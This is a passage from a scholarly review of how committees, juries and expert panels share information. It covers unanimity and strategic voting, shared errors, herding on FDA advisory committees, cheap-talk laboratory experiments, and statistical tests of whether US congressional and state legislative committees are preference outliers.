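Under unanimity this uncertainty doesn't help, because the tough juror can lie and still block a conviction alone if the other reports turn out to favor innocence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under quite general conditions, unanimity allows full honesty only if the members could never disagree about which decision the evidence supports. They also point out that making panel members declare their biases before a discussion removes the uncertainty that can keep them honest.

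These results concern claims that nobody can check. If jurors can show their evidence, a cautious juror has no need to hide evidence of guilt under unanimity, because one vote can block a conviction. Cautious jurors can therefore treat a colleague who shows nothing as having evidence of innocence, so a tough juror gains nothing by hiding such evidence. Under majority rule, a cautious juror might want to hide evidence of guilt, which makes silence harder to interpret. Unanimity therefore looks better for a panel that discusses documents and data than for one that shares impressions that can't be verified.

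The result that members with known differences cannot all be fully honest also depends on how one models evidence. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, allow the consistency of members' information to matter as well as its direction, and find that members with different standards can share all their information.

Members also have to gather evidence. As with a committee under the open rule, whoever does this work puts in all the effort but shares the benefit, so each member may leave it to the others. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) shows that a panel can reduce this problem by committing in advance to reject the option it favors unless the evidence is stronger than it would otherwise require. This conservative rule gives members more reason to collect evidence, but once the evidence is in, the panel will want to break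 its commitment, like a floor that has promised a closed rule.

### When members share the same errors

Experts on a panel have often read the same studies and trained in the same methods. If a study is misleading, it misleads all of them, and adding members does not correct the error.

Suppose every member relies on the same clinical trial, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each member independently interprets it correctly with probability 5/6. A single member is then right 70% of the time, as in Condorcet's example, because 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. A majority vote corrects members' mistakes in interpreting the trial but not errors in the trial itself.

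| Members | Majority right, independent evidence | Majority right, one shared trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.7% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | 80.0% |

The first two extra members provide more than half of the possible improvement. Going from five members to eleven adds less than two percentage points, and no panel of any size can do better than 80%. The same limit applies to any advisers who depend on a common source, including several copies of one AI model.

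Two outsiders with different evidence can improve a decision more than any number of extra panel members who have read the same trial. Suppose a very large panel relies on the trial, and each outsider has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the decision-maker overrules the panel only when both outsiders disagree with it, the decision is right 82.6% of the time.

Shared errors also make agreement much weaker evidence that a panel is right. When eleven members all vote the same way, the odds that they are right are about 11,000 to 1 if their evidence is independent, but only 4 to 1 if they all relied on the same trial. An official who wrongly assumes the evidence is independent will be far too confident in the panel's decision.

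*When Consensus Acquits* points out that standard models of collective verdicts assume independent evidence, and it analyzes courts whose judges someone may have captured. An honest court is hardest to distinguish from a captured one when the judges are unanimous. When capture is possible, the best rule can be to acquit if the vote to convict is unanimous and to convict if there is some dissent, as the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, did. This rule is extreme, but the reason for distrusting unanimity applies to any panel whose members share a source of error.

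### Herding on FDA advisory committees

The FDA's advisory committees offer unusually good evidence on real panels, because their meetings have public transcripts and the agency changed the voting procedure for all of them at once. Before August 2007, members announced and explained their votes in turn. After the change, they voted simultaneously, usually by pressing electronic buttons, and then gave their reasons.

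The FDA wanted to stop later voters from copying earlier ones. A member who sees the first two colleagues agree may have good reason to follow them, since their two pieces of evidence outweigh the member's one. Everyone who votes later can reason the same way, and then their own evidence doesn't affect the result. If all members did this, a panel of eleven with independent evidence that is 70% accurate would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 92% under simultaneous voting.

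Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. This difference could arise because the later drugs were harder to judge, so Newham and Midjord estimated a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has private evidence and a standard of proof, and under sequential voting some members also take account of earlier votes. The simultaneous votes show how members behave when they can't see one another's choices, and the order of the sequential votes helps identify who followed whom.

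They estimate that about half of the members were willing to let earlier votes sway them, including 55% of temporary members and 38% of regular members. But only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, in which the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes. Even a small share of herd votes can make a panel look much more certain than it is. In simulations of a question on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand, herding raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%.

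A second study of the change, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016, with 1,091 votes. It attributes much of the fall in unanimity to the discussion before the vote. When members know they won't see their colleagues' votes, they have more reason to find out beforehand what those colleagues think. The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion by how widely its words varied in meaning. After the change, discussions became broader, members' speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that named another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

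With controls for the product, the question and the committee's makeup, the estimated chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5% to 32.1%. Broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of that fall, and the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this is right, Newham and Midjord may have overestimated herding. Their model has no discussion stage, so their estimate of the influence of earlier votes could include the effects of a narrow discussion. But a wide vocabulary is only a rough sign that members have shared what they know. The split between discussion and herding also assumes that nothing else changed both the discussions and the votes.

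The same study tracked 215 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. Six of the 70 drugs from the sequential period later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with five of 145 from the simultaneous period. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 14 of 43 from the sequential period later received one, compared with six of 68 from the simultaneous period. The committees hadn't become noticeably stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after.

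The dangers of newer drugs have had less time to emerge. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a statistically significant fall in new boxed warnings, but not in withdrawals. Every committee switched at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. The fall in unanimity persists when the researchers compare only the three years on either side of the change, which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation. The improvement in drug safety is more doubtful because the evidence comes from a few dozen drugs.

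*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an earlier study of one FDA device panel between 1997 and 2005, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This seems to be evidence against herding, which should have drawn them toward the majority. But the study excluded unanimous votes, in which herding would have been most complete. The pattern also appeared in meetings with simultaneous voting, so the order of speaking may matter even when members cannot see each other's votes before casting their own.

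Financial ties are the most obvious source of bias on these committees, but their effect on votes is unclear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak tendency for members with conflicts to favor approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite tendency under a broader one. Members' votes were more strongly related to their expertise than to their financial conflicts. In the study of the 2007 change, committees with larger financial conflicts had broader discussions, possibly because the FDA grants exceptions to people whose knowledge is hard to replace. Excluding everyone with a financial tie could therefore leave a panel with less evidence.

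## Laboratory tests of committee advice and panel voting

FDA transcripts record how panel members voted but not what each member privately believed beforehand, and records of Congress have the same gap. To tell whether a committee exaggerated, a researcher has to know what the committee knew, and Battaglini and colleagues point out that field data rarely contain this. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the state of the world, shows it to the experts and sets each person's bias through the payment formula. Experiments can also help determine whether people would reach Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, Krishna and Morgan's, or neither, which theory leaves open.

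### A legislature of students

Battaglini and colleagues recruited 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for their main treatments. In each round a computer drew a state between 0 and 100, which the experts saw but the student playing the floor did not. The bias, which everyone knew, was 10 or 20, equivalent to 0.1 or 0.2 in the earlier examples.

In the treatments with two experts, one wanted a decision above the state and the other wanted one equally far below it. Both experts sent the floor a number at the same time. Under the open rule, the floor could choose any decision from 0 to 100. Under the closed rule, it had to choose between the first expert's number and a status quo of 50, and the second expert's number served only as advice. Two other treatments had one expert and an open rule. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds, changed partners at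 random, and earned more the closer the decision was to their own ideal.

The table shows the floor's average loss, which Battaglini and colleagues report as a negative payoff. Dividing by 10,000 converts these figures to the scale used in the earlier sections. Where there are two predictions, Gilligan and Krehbiel's comes first and Krishna and Morgan's second.

| Design | Observed loss, bias 10 | Predicted loss, bias 10 | Observed loss, bias 20 | Predicted loss, bias 20 |
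|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule, two experts | 94 | 53 or 0 | 307 | 427 or 0 |
| Closed rule, two experts | 131 | 73 or 13 | 368 | 187 or 107 |
| Open rule, one expert | 134 | 308 | 383 | 608 |

A floor that ignored all advice and always chose 50 would lose 833 on average, so the experts were useful in every treatment, even with the higher bias.

Doubling the bias roughly tripled the floor's loss in all three designs. Students in the same session affect one another, so the tests treat each session as a single observation, which leaves only four per treatment in the two designs with two experts. In each of these two designs, the floor did better in every lower-bias session than in any higher-bias session. If bias made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 70 times (*p* = 0.014), the lowest p-value this test can give with two groups of four.

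### What the closed rule did

The closed rule moved decisions toward the ideal point of the expert who wrote the bill. The floor got almost exactly that expert's ideal in 60.5% of rounds at the lower bias and 37% at the higher one. It got its own ideal in about 3% and 2% of rounds. Under the closed rule, the distributional loss was 44 at the lower bias and 42 at the higher one, compared with 1 and 7 under the open rule. These differences also reached the highest level of statistical significance possible with four sessions.

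In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor gets better information in return for this concession. Informational loss should be lower under the closed rule than under the open rule, falling from 53 to 36 at the lower bias and from 427 to 171 at the higher one. Among the students, it went from 93 to 87 at the lower bias and from 301 to 326 at the higher one, and neither difference was significant. The predicted gains did not appear partly because the floor kept the status quo in some states where it passes a bill in both equilibria. At the lower bias, for example, the first expert should offer a compromise when the state is between 60 and 80, but the result was often either that expert's ideal or 50.

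Overall, the floor did better with the right to amend. The difference was marginally significant at the lower bias (*p* = 0.057) and not significant at the higher one (*p* = 0.17). At the higher bias, where the two theories give opposite advice, the students' results lean toward Krishna and Morgan's advice to keep the open rule. Their reason for that advice was that the floor would learn the whole truth, but in the experiment it fell far short of that.

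I don't consider this ranking of the rules settled. In an additional treatment, the second expert could answer the bill by naming a range of states instead of a single number, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's original model. At the lower bias, the floor's loss under the closed rule then fell from 131 to 75, below its loss of 94 under the open rule in the main treatment.

### Why the second expert added so little

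Both theories predict that a second, opposed expert will help the floor greatly at the lower bias, but the floor's loss fell only from 134 to 94. At the higher bias, it fell from 383 to 307. Neither drop was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the second expert was useless, because the average loss ranged from 88 to 207 among the four groups with one expert and the lower bias. With that much variation, the test could easily miss a real improvement of 30%.

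Battaglini and colleagues attribute the disappointing result partly to a confusion effect, in which a floor that receives conflicting advice ignores both experts and chooses 50. The advice conflicted in more than 95% of rounds, with one expert's number above the state and the other's below it. The average gap between the two numbers was 48 at the lower bias and 75 at the higher one. The floor chose a number within half a point of 50 in 4% of rounds at the lower bias and 11% at the higher one, although the state itself was that close to 50 in about 1% of rounds or fewer. Floors with a single expert chose such numbers less often, and the difference was significant at the higher bias.

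However, a floor that chooses 50 may have listened to both experts. Experts often sent the most extreme numbers available, 0 and 100, which average 50. At the higher bias, some experts said 100 when the state was only a little above 20, and others said 0 when it was nearly 70. A floor that hears 0 and 100 has therefore learned very little, and 50 is a sensible response. The other part of the explanation, which seems more important to me, is that a single expert was much more informative than the theory predicts, so a second had less to add.

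### Which equilibrium did the students reach?

The results fit Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium better than Krishna and Morgan's. Under the open rule, the floor's decision rose by 0.85 for each unit of the state at the lower bias and by 0.60 at the higher one. It would have risen one for one at both if the floor could learn the exact state from two opposed experts. Decisions also bunched around 50 at the higher bias, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predict. Under the closed rule, the floor almost never got its ideal outcome, although Krishna and Morgan predict that it would in many states.

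But the students weren't playing Gilligan and Krehbiel's strategies either. In that equilibrium, the experts agree when the state is very high or very low, but the students acting as experts hardly ever agreed. Mostly they exaggerated, often beyond what they wanted, and the floor chose something near the average. This rule of thumb also produces worse decisions when the bias is larger, because bigger exaggerations hit the ends of the scale more often and then reveal less. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that more biased committees are less informative, but gives less support to the strategic reasoning behind it.

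Battaglini and colleagues repeated their treatments, with variations, on another 233 students, some of whom kept the same partners throughout. Several comparisons gained or lost statistical significance, but none was significant in the opposite direction.

### Single experts reveal more than they should

Experimenters often find overcommunication when there is one expert, meaning that people's decisions follow the state more closely than they would in the most informative equilibrium. In the Hong Kong experiment, the floor lost 134, compared with the 308 that the theory predicts.

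Experts usually overstate the true state and decision-makers discount what they hear, although an expert who expects the discount should exaggerate more. One experiment suggests that people gradually learn to do this. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two experts send messages at the same time, with each expert's bias known only to that expert. Exaggeration grew over the rounds, and communication broke down. Even so, the experts exaggerated less than would have been best for them, and they responded too little to their own biases and to their opponents' earlier behavior.

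Overcommunication might also occur because experiments make experts send a number. In English, an expert can say "it's fairly high", the kind of vague message that Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium requires. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 participants, mostly Pittsburgh undergraduates, in sessions they ran in October 2017. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the expert wanted a decision 40 or 80 above it. Experts sent numbers in half of the sessions and wrote messages in a free text box in the other half.

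Free text made the advice more informative. The correlation between the state and the decision was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. With the smaller bias, Minozzi and Woon's estimates imply that decisions missed the state by about 30 on average with text and 37 with numbers, compared with 41 in the most informative equilibrium. With the larger bias, the only equilibrium is babbling, which gives an average miss of 50. The students missed by 47 with text and 50 with numbers, so the decision-makers gained little or nothing from the advice, while the experts gained about $1.16 a round from text.

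More bias still meant less information in both formats. But Minozzi and Woon observe that one would also expect this pattern from people who follow simple rules of behavior and never reach an equilibrium.

### Second opinions on one issue and on two

Other experiments have found little benefit from a second expert when there is a single issue. In Minozzi and Woon (2019), *The limited value of a second opinion*, experts spoke in turn, and the experimenters varied the number of experts, the size of their biases and whether those biases pointed the same way. Decision-makers got the same amount of information from two experts as from one, whatever the biases. This result differs from Krishna and Morgan's model of experts who speak in turn, in which an expert with the opposite bias always helps.

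In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari charged experts for misreporting. Adding a rival expert with conflicting interests again did not give the decision-maker more information. It also left the experts worse off, because they spent more on misreporting than they gained from it. The experts revealed less than in the most informative equilibrium, so experiments don't always find overcommunication.

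A second expert is more useful when there are two issues. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version of Battaglini's scheme with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and the decision-maker tried to match both. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When each expert's ideal always matched the decision-maker's on one part, the decision-maker found the true state 73% of the time with two experts and 45% with one. In a harder version, where this alignment failed in some states, the figures were 48% and 39%.

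Lai and colleagues then allowed each expert to speak about only one part of the state. Decision-makers now followed the advice almost every time, and the experts told the truth much more often, even in states where their interests were not aligned. The improvement disappeared when the experimenters removed one of the four states, so that two reports could together describe a state that no longer existed. Ambrus and Takahashi had identified this problem in theory.

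In Vespa and Wilson (2016), *Communication with multiple senders*, 249 New York University students faced a much larger problem, in which the state was a point on each of two circles, with 129,600 possible combinations. In the easiest treatment, each expert was unbiased on one circle, so the decision-maker only had to follow each expert on that circle. Decisions were exactly right 23% of the time and averaged 77% on a scale where uninformed guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%.

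In the other two treatments, both experts were biased on both circles. The decision-maker could still learn the whole truth in theory, but the average score fell to 57% in one treatment and 40% in the other. In the hardest treatment, the experts' biases were opposed on the first circle and identical on the second. The gap between their reports on the first circle therefore shows how much they exaggerated in total, and the decision-maker should subtract half of that gap from their average report on the second. The students instead subtracted about 29 degrees regardless of the gap.

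This counts against the more elaborate form of Battaglini's scheme, in which the floor adjusts one part of a bill according to reports about another. The students in Vespa and Wilson's experiment had played every role by the end, and they responded quite sensibly to bias within each issue, but they did not adjust in this way across issues. Vespa and Wilson suggest framing a debate so that each expert is unbiased on one of the issues, so that the decision-maker would not need to calculate any adjustments. Someone would have to know the biases well enough to frame the issues correctly.

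### Would the floor have done better by delegating?

Dessein's result that delegating usually beats listening depends on biased advice being as vague as it is in equilibrium, so overcommunication weakens the case for delegating. No decision in the Hong Kong experiment could exceed 100, so if a single expert had been given full authority and chosen the best available decision for itself, the floor would have lost 93 points at the lower bias and 347 at the higher one. In theory, the floor would lose more than 200 points more by listening at either bias. The students' actual losses from listening were only about 40 points greater than the losses from delegating would have been.

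This comparison is a calculation, since no expert in that experiment had full authority. Of the rules the students tried, the closed rule came closest, but it gave the first expert only part of an agency's power. People might also use real authority differently than the model assumes, for instance by taking less than they could.

### Juries that must be unanimous

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested in the laboratory Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that a unanimity rule leads some jurors to convict against their own evidence. They used juries of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without deliberation.

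When verdicts must be unanimous and each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, the theory predicts that a juror whose evidence points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that a large fraction of jurors with such evidence voted to convict under unanimity, roughly in line with the theory. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

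The verdicts fit the theory less well than the votes did. The theory predicts that a jury of six with the same quality of evidence will convict about 19% of innocent defendants if the vote must be unanimous and 7% if four votes are enough. But Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries.

They explain both results with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. Mistakes matter a lot under unanimity because one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction. As a rough illustration, if each of the six jurors followed the theory but accidentally cast the opposite vote 15% of the time, unanimity would convict about 10% of innocent defendants and majority rule about 13%, reversing the ranking that the theory predicts. These mistakes would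 also let more guilty defendants go free. Feddersen and Pesendorfer seem to be right that unanimity changes how people vote, but their conclusion that it endangers the innocent holds only if jurors hardly ever make mistakes.

### From students to legislators

Paying students according to a formula gives them the goals that the models assume. The experiments can therefore test whether ordinary people with those goals behave as the models predict, but not whether members of Congress have such goals. Participants also usually knew each other's biases exactly, while a legislator has to infer a colleague's aims from speeches, votes and the colleague's district. Minozzi and Woon's 2016 experiment, in which communication broke down, is closer to a legislator's situation.

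The Hong Kong experiment also left out much of Gilligan and Krehbiel's original argument for the closed rule. Experts learned the state for free, so the experiment couldn't test whether the closed rule gives a committee more reason to do research, which is the strongest argument for the rule. No treatment combined one expert with a closed rule. The software also enforced the closed rule, so the floor couldn't break it by amending a bill after seeing it.

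Unlike the students, legislators have staff who could compare reports across issues, and they deal with the same colleagues for years, so a committee that misleads the floor can lose its trust. Keeping the same partners for 30 rounds made little difference in Hong Kong, but those partners were anonymous and interacted for only half an afternoon, so the result is weak evidence about legislators who work together for years.

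Political context may also change behavior. In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) described the same game to some participants in political language and to others in abstract terms. The political wording led experts to exaggerate more in the direction of their biases in the early rounds, but by the last round both groups were exaggerating persistently.

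## Statistical tests of whether committees are more extreme than Congress

Political scientists have tried to measure the biases of committee members in Congress to test two rival theories of why committees exist. If committees exist so that members can trade favors, many committees should be preference outliers, meaning that their typical member is markedly more extreme than the chamber's typical member. If they exist to inform the floor, most should resemble the chamber.

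Evans (2011), in *Congressional Committees*, explains that Krehbiel's version of the informational theory allowed for exceptions. A chamber should tolerate an outlying committee if the committee's expertise is great enough to make up for its bias.

### Ratings from interest groups

Many interest groups pick a set of floor votes each year and score every member of Congress by how often they voted the group's way. *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?* (Krehbiel 1990) used these ratings to compare committees with their chamber in the 96th to 99th Congresses (1979 to 1986). With a few exceptions, the tests could not confidently reject the hypothesis that a committee and its chamber had the same preferences.

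Krehbiel's 1991 book used ratings from fourteen groups for 1985 and 1986. Two measured general ideology, and the rest focused more on particular issues. Evans reports that most House committees did not differ significantly from the full House on general ideology. For nine committees, Krehbiel also had ratings that matched the committee's subject. The clearest outlier was Armed Services, which was significantly more pro-defense than the House. A few others, such as Education and Labor, differed from the House on some ratings, but most of these differences were not statistically significant.

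### How much bias can a test on 40 members detect?

A committee is a small group, so its average rating can differ noticeably from the chamber's by luck alone. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and a committee has 40 of the House's 435 members. If the House filled the committee at random, the standard error of its average rating would be

(30/√40) × √(395/434) = 4.5 points.

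The second factor adjusts for the committee making up a sizable part of the House. In a test at the usual 5% level, the committee counts as an outlier only if its average differs from the chamber's by at least 8.9 points.

Suppose the assignment process favors members who are, on average, 5 points above the chamber. The test will detect this difference only about 20% of the time. It will detect a 10-point difference about 60% of the time, and a difference of nearly 13 points 80% of the time. If twenty such committees all leaned by 5 points, the test would flag about four of them, and a researcher could fairly describe the result as "a few exceptions". Krehbiel's results therefore count against the claim that most committees are extreme, but they are compatible with many committees having a moderate bias.

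The ratings don't show whether a 5-point difference matters, because nobody knows how many rating points correspond to a bias of 0.1 in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. A significance test shows whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but the models' predictions depend on its size.

### Why votes on the floor may hide a bias

Hall and Grofman (1990) argue in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias* that floor votes are unsuitable for testing any claim about outliers. If distributive theory is right, members from cities vote for farm subsidies on the floor in return for farm members' votes on transit. A farm group that scores those votes will then give both kinds of member high ratings, so the better the trade works, the more the agriculture committee will look like the chamber, even if it is biased.

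Vote trading should make a committee's ratings harder to tell apart from the chamber's, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats similar ratings as evidence against trading. It is less of a problem when a test finds that a committee is an outlier, because the difference shows up despite any trading.

Hall and Grofman also reject any general claim that committees are or aren't outliers. They expect bias to depend on a committee's subject and on who cares about it, and they tested this in one policy area, agriculture. Using the importance of agriculture in each senator's state instead of floor votes, they found that the Senate panels responsible for farm policy tended to be more pro-farmer than the Senate as a whole. They conclude that committee bias is "not so much rare as it is conditional".

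### Comparing real committees with random ones

The models treat the median member as decisive, but most early tests compared averages and assumed that ratings follow a bell curve. In 1994, Tim Groseclose avoided both problems by comparing real committees with randomly drawn ones. To test the Agriculture Committee, which had 43 members, he simulated 20,000 random committees of 43 House members and recorded each one's median rating. A real committee counts as an outlier if few of the random committees have a median at least as far from the chamber's median as its own.

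Espino and Franz (2003), in *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress*, replicated these tests for 1985. They also repeated the simulations with each committee's actual party ratio, because a purely random draw does not reflect the majority party's control of every committee. The 1985 House had 253 Democrats and 182 Republicans, so 12% of random 45-member committees would have a Republican majority. The table shows some of the results.

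| Committee | Source of ratings | Random committees at least as extreme | The same, with the actual party ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | American Security Council | Almost none | Almost none |
| Appropriations | US Chamber of Commerce | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Foreign Affairs | American Security Council | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Education and Labor | AFL-CIO labor federation | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Agriculture | National Farmers Union | 28.6% | 32.2% |
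| Interior | League of Conservation Voters | 53.8% | 69.8% |

Groseclose ran 21 tests on ten committees, and two of the tests, for Armed Services and Appropriations, gave p-values below 5%. Each p-value counts only random committees that lean the same way as the real one, so about one test in ten, or two of the 21, would fall below 5% by chance. Only the Armed Services result is too extreme to attribute to chance.

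When random committees are restricted to the actual party ratio, the number of outliers rises from two to four. Espino and Franz conclude that the restriction makes no significant difference overall, and four isn't far above what chance would produce. But the restriction does change the results for individual committees, and it should matter more in a closely divided House. In 1997, when there were 226 Republicans and 209 Democrats, 39% of random committees would have had a Democratic majority. Espino and Franz ran eight tests for that year and found one outlier, the Resources Committee on environmental ratings, with or without the restriction.

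These results don't support informational theory either. A chamber that chose its committees for the quality of their advice would correct accidental bias as well as deliberate bias, so its committees should be closer to the chamber than randomly chosen ones. Groseclose tested for this too, but found no case among the 21 in which the committee's median was so close to the chamber's that chance was an unlikely explanation. The data could not rule out random assignment in favor of any of the theories.

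### A committee with extremes on both sides

The Interior Committee's median looks ordinary in the table, but its members were split by party. On the same environmental ratings, its Democrats were further from the House median than 99.7% of random groups of Democrats, and its Republicans were further out on the other side than 98% of random groups of Republicans. The Republicans also look extreme on ratings from Public Citizen's Congress Watch, a consumer group. Groseclose missed this by miscoding their median rating as 70 instead of 7.

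Groseclose, like Espino and Franz, treats a committee split between opposing extremes as evidence for Weingast and Marshall's version of distributive theory, in which each party sends its extremists. But such a committee also fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory, in which a heterogeneous committee can inform the floor well. A test of medians can't detect a split committee, and finding one would not show which theory is right.

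The evidence comes from one committee. In 42 tests of party groups, chance alone should produce about two results this unusual. With the coding error corrected, there were four, three of them for the Interior Committee, where the ratings overlap.

### Measuring what a district needs

Scott Adler and John Lapinski tested whether committees were representative by using the economic, social and geographic characteristics of members' districts instead of votes. This work and Adler's later research covered 1943 to 1998, and Evans reports that both found ample evidence of unrepresentative committees.

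Ratings and district data can lead to different conclusions about the same committee. Suppose a quarter of House members represent farm districts, but half of the 40 members of the agriculture committee do. Random assignment would produce that many farm members less than once in a thousand times, so the committee is clearly an outlier. Now suppose farm members score 20 points higher than other members on a farm group's rating. The committee's average rating is then only 5 points above the chamber's, a difference that the earlier test would detect about 20% of the time. Any vote trading would reduce the 20-point gap and make the difference even harder to detect.

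Across the literature, Evans finds that outlier committees are rarest when researchers use general measures of ideology, more common when they use ratings from specialized groups, and most common when they use district characteristics relevant to the committee's work. *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) applied several statistical methods to specialized ratings over a longer period than earlier studies had covered, and found that the choice of measure largely explained why those studies had disagreed. Every committee that a conditional version of distributive theory predicted would be an outlier showed signs of being one.

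Cox and McCubbins's results also suggest which committees are likely to be biased. They studied the Congresses from 1947 to 1988 using ratings and NOMINATE scores, which place members on a scale estimated from all their floor votes, and found more biased committees than Krehbiel had. They expected bias where a committee's decisions matter greatly to a few districts and little to the rest, as with Agriculture or Interior, and where the affected groups want similar things. On committees whose decisions affect everyone, such as Appropriations, they expected each party to insist on members who represent it well. The evidence mostly fit these expectations. However, a committee whose Democrats and Republicans each represent their own party will usually resemble the chamber as well, so representative committees are consistent with both the partisan theory and the informational one.

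### State legislatures

The US House is one chamber, and its committees are not independent observations, but the American states provide many more legislatures to study. Overby and Kazee (2000), in *Outlying committees in the statehouse*, examined the lower houses of 12 states using roll-call votes, surveys and constituency characteristics. They found that outlying committees were rare, especially among those most important for controlling the chamber's business.

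*Legislative organization theory and committee preference outliers* extended the search to 42 state senates. Senates often take up bills that the lower house has already worked on, so they might need unbiased advice less and have more outlying committees. But outliers were the exception there too, and differences in the states' politics, culture and institutions could not explain where they occurred.

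These studies make it harder to argue that Congress's committees look representative only because researchers relied on floor votes. But many state committees are small, and Overby and Kazee used simple tests of averages. With the same spread of ratings as before, a test on a 15-member committee in a chamber of 100 would detect a 10-point bias only about 29% of the time. So the rarity of outliers in the states is better evidence against extreme committees than against moderately biased ones.

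*Jurisdiction, institutional structure, and committee representativeness* found that a state committee's subject had little effect on how well it represented its chamber, contrary to what Cox and McCubbins's account would suggest. The number of effective parties and the professionalism of the legislature mattered more. This may be because competitive parties insist on committee seats in proportion to their strength, which by itself keeps many committees from becoming outliers. In that case, representative committees could be a by-product of party bargaining and have nothing to do with information.

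Measuring outliers by campaign contributions gives a different result. *Evaluating the representativeness of state legislative committees* looked for "financial outliers" on five committees in each chamber of five states, and found that contributions from relevant interests were linked to committee membership, though the pattern varied. Donors may help sympathetic members win seats on these committees, or they may give to whoever holds the seats, so contributions are a doubtful measure of what members wanted before they joined.

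### How members get their seats

Distributive theorists assume that members largely choose their own committees. Cox and McCubbins point out that House parties denied more than 40% of first-term members' requests, and that loyal members were more likely to get a transfer to another committee. But *A matching theory perspective on legislative organization* (Thakur 2025) shows that, in the Senate, the requests themselves can be misleading.

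Senate Republicans choose roughly in order of seniority, so a senator can do no better than ask for the committee they most want. Senate Democrats first try to give everyone their first choice, with a party committee voting on who gets a seat when too many senators want it, and then fill the remaining seats from second choices. A Democrat who asks for a popular committee and loses may find that their second choice is already full, so it is safer to list a less popular committee first. Weingast and Marshall noted that members tend to get their first or second choice, but if members ask only for what they expect to get, this doesn't show that they end up on the committees they most want.

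Thakur finds modest support for this in the requests. First-term Democrats were about 8% less likely than their colleagues to list a prestigious committee as their first choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Republicans showed no such pattern, but their data cover only two Congresses. The argument from the assignment rules is stronger than this evidence. A party that assigns seats by seniority is not selecting for expertise or closeness to the chamber's preferences, so if its committee members turn out to be representative, informational theory doesn't explain why. The Democratic leadership can consider expertise when assigning seats, but it can also consider loyalty.

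Members may also want a committee seat for reasons that theories based on trade or information don't cover. In *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection*, Ryan used votes inside House committees from 1995 to 2017 to measure how sharply each committee split by party. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans voting yes averaged 54 percentage points on Agriculture and 94 on Rules. Ryan finds that members from ideologically extreme districts tend to join more partisan committees, and members from moderate districts more bipartisan ones, because this helps them show voters where they stand.

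If strongly liberal and strongly conservative members are drawn to the same committees, those committees may still have a median close to the chamber's. They would then look representative in Krehbiel's tests. They might even give the floor better advice than a committee of moderates, although nobody would have designed them to do so.

### What would a finding of outliers refute?

The evidence suggests that committees are neither generally extreme nor generally representative of Congress. Some committees that oversee programs with concentrated local benefits draw members from the districts that benefit, and Armed Services was clearly more hawkish than the House in the mid-1980s. This counts against the simplest informational prediction, that the floor wants every committee's preferences to be as close as possible to its own. It doesn't refute the broader idea that legislatures organize themselves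 to obtain expertise, because in several informational models the floor does best with a biased committee, for instance when a lobbyist will confide only in sympathetic members.

Even in Gilligan and Krehbiel's basic model, the floor may prefer a biased committee that will do research to an unbiased one that won't. A member from a farm district is likely to want larger subsidies, but also to know more about farming or find it easier to learn. District characteristics therefore measure both preferences and expertise. Adler and Lapinski's evidence shows that committee members' districts differ from the average, but it can't show whether members are given their seats to benefit their constituents or to make use of their knowledge.

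Finding no outliers in measures based on floor votes would be equally inconclusive for distributive theory. Finding that committee members' districts were no different from other districts would be stronger evidence against the theory, at least for committees that hand out local benefits.

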